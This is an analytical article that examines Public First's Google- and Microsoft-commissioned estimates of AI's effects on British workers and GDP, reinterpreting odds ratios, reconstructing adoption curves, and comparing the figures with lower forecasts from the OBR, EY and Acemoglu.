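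The union result is more reliable. The survey before the training had 145 responses, about 13 of them from daily users, and the one three months later had 122, about 35 of them from daily users. If everyone who answered the last survey had also answered the first, drop-out can't explain the increase of about 22 daily users. The training probably had an effect, but these surveys can't show how large it was.

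Participants also estimated how much time AI saved them. Public First put the average at 122 hours a year, 22% more than its own model had predicted. It said workers in each of the three groups saved that much, but its chapters on two of the groups give lower figures. School staff reported saving 2.9 hours a week, or 109 hours a year. Union members reported 2.1 hours a week, or about 12.5 working days a year (94 hours, at 7.5 hours a day). Small-business staff must therefore have raised the average. All these figures are rough, because nobody timed any tasks and participants chose from broad bands, such as one to three hours a week. In the King's survey, only 33% of workers who used AI thought it made them better at their job, and 47% thought it made no difference.

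Public First's findings on why people avoid AI don't depend on a comparison group, and may be more useful to an employer. When it asked education workers why they didn't use generative AI at work, 38% said it wasn't relevant to their job, 27% said they lacked training and only 16% said they didn't trust it. Public First had expected distrust to be the main obstacle in schools. Teachers in the focus groups also worried that using AI was cheating. A clear statement from the head teacher could presumably fix that at no cost.

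### Do advanced users get more promotions?

For the 2026 study, Public First divided UK adults into non-users (10%), beginners (38%), intermediate users (37%) and advanced users (15%). Advanced users reported saving 7.7 hours a week across work and personal life, compared with 2.7 for beginners. Public First claims that advanced users were "84% more likely" to have got a promotion in the last year, after allowing for age, gender, ethnicity, education, sector and business size.

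The 84% comes from an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of a promotion are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Public First used logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of an outcome. Its coefficient for advanced use was 0.608, which converts to an odds ratio like this:

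e^0.608 ≈ 1.84

So the odds of promotion were 84% higher for advanced users, which is not the same as being 84% more likely to get one. Since 47% of advanced users reported a promotion, it is possible to work out roughly what the ratio implies for everybody else:

Odds for advanced users: 0.47 / 0.53 ≈ 0.887

Odds for other workers: 0.887 / 1.84 ≈ 0.482

Share of other workers promoted: 0.482 / 1.482 ≈ 0.325, or about 32.5%

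Advanced users were therefore about 45% more likely to report a promotion (47 / 32.5 ≈ 1.45). This figure is approximate because the 47% is a raw share, while the odds ratio adjusts for differences between the groups. The gap is still large, but about half the size of the published one.

The exaggeration is greater for more common outcomes. Public First also describes advanced users as 87% more likely to feel confident at work. If 80% of other workers felt confident, an odds ratio of 1.87 would mean that about 88% of advanced users did, making them only 10% more likely to feel confident.

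Even the corrected gap may not mean that using AI well gets people promoted. The regression did not control for ambition or seniority. Ambitious people may both learn new tools and seek promotion, and 32% of advanced users were directors or top executives, compared with 3% of non-users. Promotion may also lead to AI use by bringing better software, more freedom to experiment and more documents to summarise. Public First suggests that senior people's greater autonomy encourages them to use AI.

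Public First sorted people into groups partly by the benefits they said they got from AI, so advanced users were bound to report more benefits, including time saved. This is less of a problem for promotions, unless people counted career progress as one of those benefits.

Public First's notes describe the promotion and salary figures as associations, not causal effects. Google was less careful, with Alessi presenting the challenge as training the other 85% so that everyone could use AI to "unlock personal progression". Even if AI skills help people win promotions, part of the advantage probably comes from having skills that colleagues lack, and that part would shrink as more people acquired them.

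Advanced users were also far more hopeful about their careers. Public First subtracted the percentage who thought AI would make their career worse from the percentage who thought it would make it better, leaving out people who expected no impact or didn't know. The scores were −11 for non-users, −6 for beginners, +26 for intermediate users and +67 for advanced users. About five in six of the advanced users who expected an effect thought AI would help them. Non-users were split fairly evenly, with about 44% expecting help and 56% harm.

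Public First suggests that people may become more positive about AI because they see what it can do. In the pilots, the share of school staff who were optimistic about technology's effect on society rose from 66% to 87% after training, which offers some support for this. But people who already like AI are also more likely to use it, and people can be both hopeful and worried about it. Graduates use generative AI much more than other people, according to DSIT. In the King's survey, graduate workers were more likely than non-graduates to be excited about AI making their jobs easier or more interesting (41% against 28%), and also more likely to be worried about AI replacing them (45% against 34%).

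## Models of AI's effect on the British economy

Public First has twice estimated how much AI could add to the British economy. *Google’s Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), produced for Google, put the gain at over £400 billion by 2030. *Unlocking the UK’s AI Potential* (May 2024), produced for Microsoft, put it at £550 billion by 2035. Britain's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year, was about £3.1 trillion in 2025–26, so either gain would be very large.

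### Yearly levels and running totals

A gain of £400 billion "by 2030" could mean that the economy will be £400 billion a year larger in 2030, or that the extra output between now and then will add up to £400 billion, which would be a much smaller effect.

Public First equated the Google figure of £400 billion with annual growth of 2.6%. At that rate, GDP would grow by roughly £530 billion over seven years, from about £2.7 trillion in 2023. This is more than £400 billion but of the same order of magnitude. If the £400 billion were a total added up over the seven years, it would require only about half a percentage point of extra growth a year, so it must be the increase in annual GDP by the end of the period.

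The Microsoft figure is a yearly level too. Public First wrote of increasing GDP by over £550 billion and compared this to adding 2% a year to growth, which over ten years would come to nearly £600 billion. But Microsoft, in *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows*, called it an opportunity "over the next 10 years", which sounds like a running total. It is also unclear which technologies would produce the gain, because the report's summary attributes it to "digital technologies such as AI and cloud", while its method section covers only generative AI.

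Public First also said that the £400 billion would bring in £200 billion for public services, which looks too high compared with another estimate in the same chapter. It calculated that if growth had not slowed since the late 2000s, the economy would be over 16% larger (16% of GDP was about £400 billion at the time) and public services would have over £150 billion more.

The £400 billion figure appeared again in April 2025, when Google published the results of its AI Works training pilots. Stanton wrote that Britain could gain "up to £400 billion in annual economic growth", half of which depended on getting the workforce to use AI. The earlier estimate was "over" £400 billion, not "up to", and "annual growth" can't be right, because growth of £400 billion every year would be about 13% a year. Morningstar's *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns* kept the original deadline and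 explained the other half better, saying that Britain would gain only £200 billion by the end of the decade if it did not close the gap in adoption. That makes more sense, since the 2023 model valued the time AI saves on people's tasks, and AI can't save workers much time if nobody at work uses it.

None of this should be confused with the £140 billion of economic activity that Public First credited to Google's products in 2025, up from £118 billion in 2023. That figure covers Search, Maps, advertising, Android and other products, many of them decades old, and it describes the present. The largest step in the 2023 version shows how such a number comes about. Public First estimated what British businesses spent on Google's search adverts and multiplied it by eight. It assumed that each £1 of advertising brings in £2, that a business gets five free clicks from ordinary search results for every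 click on an advert, and that a free click is worth 70% as much:

2 + (0.7 × 5 × 2) − 1 = 8

The £140 billion overstates what Britain would lose without Google, because many of those businesses would have found customers some other way. The figure is also not an estimate of AI's effect.

### How the Microsoft model works

The £550 billion comes from a task-based model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks and asks how many of them AI could speed up. Public First adapted a method that Eloundou and colleagues had published in 2023. It went roughly like this:

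1. Public First took over 17,000 combinations of tasks and occupations from O*NET, an American database that lists what people in each occupation do.
2. It asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, how likely it was that a language model, or a tool built on one, could significantly cut the time each task takes. GPT-4 had to set out reasons for and against before giving its answer.
3. It added up the tasks in each occupation and matched the American occupations to British ones.
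4. It weighted each occupation by its share of all British pay, and used labour's share of national income to turn the result into a share of GDP.
5. It assumed that generative AI would take about 20 years from 2022 to spread through the economy, along an S-curve. Adoption is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last users join.

To illustrate the weighting with invented numbers, suppose AI could save 20% of the working time in an occupation that earns 2% of all pay. That saving is worth 0.4% of the national pay bill. If pay makes up 60% of GDP, the saving is worth 0.24% of GDP, or about £7 billion a year once everyone in the occupation uses AI.

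The 2023 Google model was an earlier version of the same idea. Public First used an unnamed language model to judge whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes, and allowed 10 to 20 years for the full effect.

### What a five-year delay costs

Public First warned that if AI took five years longer to spread, the gain in 2035 would be over £150 billion smaller. This figure follows mainly from the adoption curve Public First had assumed.

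The following reconstruction is not Public First's own calculation. It uses a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, on which the share of adoption t years after 2022 is:

1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the halfway point in years and k sets how steep the curve is. If adoption goes from 1% to 99% in 20 years, m is 10 and k is about 0.46. By 2035, 13 years in, adoption is about 80%. Stretching the curve to 25 years lowers that to 55%, which cuts the £550 billion by nearly a third.

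| Assumed curve | 2035 adoption, 20-year spread | 2035 adoption, 25-year spread | Cut to the £550 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 99% | 80% | 55% | About £174 billion |
| From 5% to 95% | 71% | 53% | About £138 billion |

The published figure lies between the two. The £550 billion and a 20-year curve are enough to calculate a figure close to it, with no other information about AI or Britain.

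The choice of 2035 also matters, because on the 1% to 99% curves the gap between the fast and slow versions is widest in about 2034. By 2042 the slow version has nearly caught up, shrinking the gap to around £34 billion a year. A delay would still mean a lot of lost output in the meantime, but most of the gain would eventually arrive.

On this reconstruction, the two models may give AI a similar value at full adoption and differ mainly on how fast it spreads. If £550 billion corresponds to 80% adoption, full adoption would be worth about £690 billion. On the 20-year curve, 29% of that, or £196 billion, would arrive by 2030, half of what Public First estimated for Google. With a 15-year spread, the middle of the range in the Google model, the 2030 figure would be about £397 billion, close to the Google estimate.

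The reconstructed curves do not fit one of Public First's results, its estimate that AI could save the public sector £12 billion by 2030 and £17 billion by 2035. Public First said it used the same approach for this estimate, but the first figure is 71% of the second, while the curves give only 36% or 50%. It must have used a different curve or a further assumption, so the reconstruction is probably not an exact copy of its model.

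### The 4% of occupations

Public First used the same task scores to examine job losses. It found that AI could automate most tasks in less than 4% of the occupations it studied, and concluded that worries about unemployment were overstated. *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* (Bezalel, 2024), a summary on the firm's website, repeated this but added that roles would still change. Microsoft said AI was unlikely to create unemployment in the short to medium term.

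The finding can't support that much because it is a share of occupations, and some occupations have far more workers than others. Britain's official classification has about 400 occupations at the level of detail Public First used, so 4% would be around 16. If those 16 included sales assistants and office clerks, they would account for far more than 4% of workers.

People can also lose their jobs when AI does much less than half of their tasks. Suppose ten people in an accounts department each save 30% of their time. Seven could now do the work of ten. The employer might keep all ten and take on more clients, or let three go. The task scores can't show which would happen, because that depends on how much more accounting clients want.

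The £550 billion estimate can't settle the question either. Public First in effect counts saved time as extra output, but saved time only adds output if people use it to produce something. If the three accountants leave and never find other work, their employer has lower costs but the country produces no more than before. The estimate depends on most people staying usefully employed, so citing it as evidence that they will is circular. Nor is it a reason to dismiss the 66% of Public First's respondents who expected AI to raise unemployment.

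### Lower estimates

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, expects much smaller gains. Its central estimate in *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) was that by 2030 AI would be adding 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If that effect builds up steadily from zero in 2025, the economy in 2030 will be about 0.6%, or roughly £19 billion, larger than it would have been without AI. Public First's figure for the same year is about twenty times as high.

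The OBR looked further ahead in *Forecasting productivity* (2025). According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), the OBR thought AI could add as much as 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade. If the effect climbed steadily to 0.8 points in 2035, the economy would be about 3.4%, or £105 billion, larger by then. Even this upper figure is less than a fifth of the £550 billion.

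Two extra points of growth also look ambitious by historical standards. The OBR expected productivity to be growing by 1.0% a year by 2030, including the effect of AI. Adding two points would take that to about 3%, compared with an average of 2.1% in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis, when computers and the internet were spreading through offices. Productivity growth reaches only 1.5% in the OBR's optimistic scenario, which combines a larger boost from AI with a better recovery from past shocks. The OBR placed its 1.0% forecast at the top of a range of outside forecasts that included the Bank of England's.

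A year of rapid AI progress has not changed the official view of productivity much. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts that productivity growth will reach 1.1% in 2031. The OBR raised the contribution from business investment but did not change its judgement of the underlying trend.

The accountancy firm EY is more optimistic than the OBR. Ingham (2026), in *EY lifts UK growth forecast to 1.6 per cent on AI investment*, reported on 2 December that EY had just raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 0.9% to 1.6%. EY's chief UK economist saw some of the strongest evidence yet that AI was making a real difference. The firm thought sustained growth from AI investment could make the economy nearly £50 billion larger by 2030, though that is still only about an eighth of £400 billion.

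The best-known low estimate is American. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Applied to Britain, that would be about £20 billion. Acemoglu also began with tasks, and took the exposed share from the same work by Eloundou and colleagues that Public First followed. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, but businesses would find it profitable to automate only 23% of those within ten years, saving about 14% of their cost:

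0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

The result depends mostly on the 23% figure, which comes from research on computer vision. Computer vision can be expensive to set up, so the figure may well be too low for a chatbot that an employee can start using immediately.

Models of this type can give very different answers because they multiply uncertain numbers together. Boston Consulting Group's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* describes a British model for 2026 to 2036 that multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI by the productivity gain on those tasks and the rise in adoption by firms. If half of tasks are exposed, the gain is 25% and adoption rises by 80 points, the result is 10%. Halving all three inputs cuts the result to an eighth of that, 1.25%, though none of the smaller inputs would look absurd.

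| Estimate | Client | Gain in yearly output | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 2023 | Google | Over £400 billion | 2030 |
| EY, 2026 | None named | Nearly £50 billion | 2030 |
| OBR, 2025, central estimate | None | About £19 billion (converted from 0.2 points) | 2030 |
| Public First, 2024 | Microsoft | £550 billion | 2035 |
| OBR, 2025, upper figure | None | About £105 billion (converted from 0.8 points) | 2035 |
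| Acemoglu, 2024, applied to Britain | None | About £20 billion (converted from 0.66%) | After ten years |

### Objections and replies

Public First asked GPT-4 what AI can do, which is an odd way to get evidence. GPT-4 has no experience of office work, and a task that looks easy in a one-line description may depend on a phone call or a colleague's memory. But Public First needed 17,000 consistent judgements, and people would have had to guess at many of them too.

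A stronger reply is that GPT-4 is old and current models can do far more. In its 2026 report for Google, Public First recommends that confident users get AI agents to carry out multi-step tasks. If the firm repeated the exercise today, more tasks would probably qualify, which would raise both the potential gain and the share of occupations in which AI could do most of the work. Anyone who cites newer models to defend the £550 billion figure therefore can't also rely on the 4% figure.

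The growth also depends on firms using the better models. The OBR cites an official survey in which 30% of businesses used at least one type of AI in September 2026, up from 15% two years earlier. The reconstructed curves give much lower adoption for 2026, at 6% or 15%. The comparison overstates how far AI has spread, though, because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts emails with it.

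The American task data are a smaller problem, because a payroll clerk in Leeds probably does much the same things as one in Ohio, and the pay data in the Microsoft model are British. Still, matching occupations between countries always loses some detail, and British and American nurses work in very different health systems.

More seriously, the 2023 figure left out the jobs and businesses that might disappear in the transition, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) and Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023). Google answered that the benefits would outweigh the damage to the job market. That may be right in the long run, if people who lose their jobs find others at least as productive. But it is a much weaker defence of a forecast for 2030, because retraining and changing jobs can take years.

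The clients, Google and Microsoft, both sell AI, and both reports call for more spending on digital skills and computing capacity. According to the Microsoft report, the economy could also grow by £5 for every extra £1 that companies spend on digital technology and skills. Public First's best reply is that it published its method, so outsiders can find the weak points. It also stated in 2023 that Google had supplied no extra data and did not endorse the estimates. But Google's head of UK business repeated the £400 billion figure in the foreword to the Google report, and the company promoted it in *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), with the qualification "under the right conditions".

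A client may influence the work mostly by choosing the question. For example, a trade union could have paid Public First to use the same task scores to estimate how many of the saved hours would lead to redundancies.
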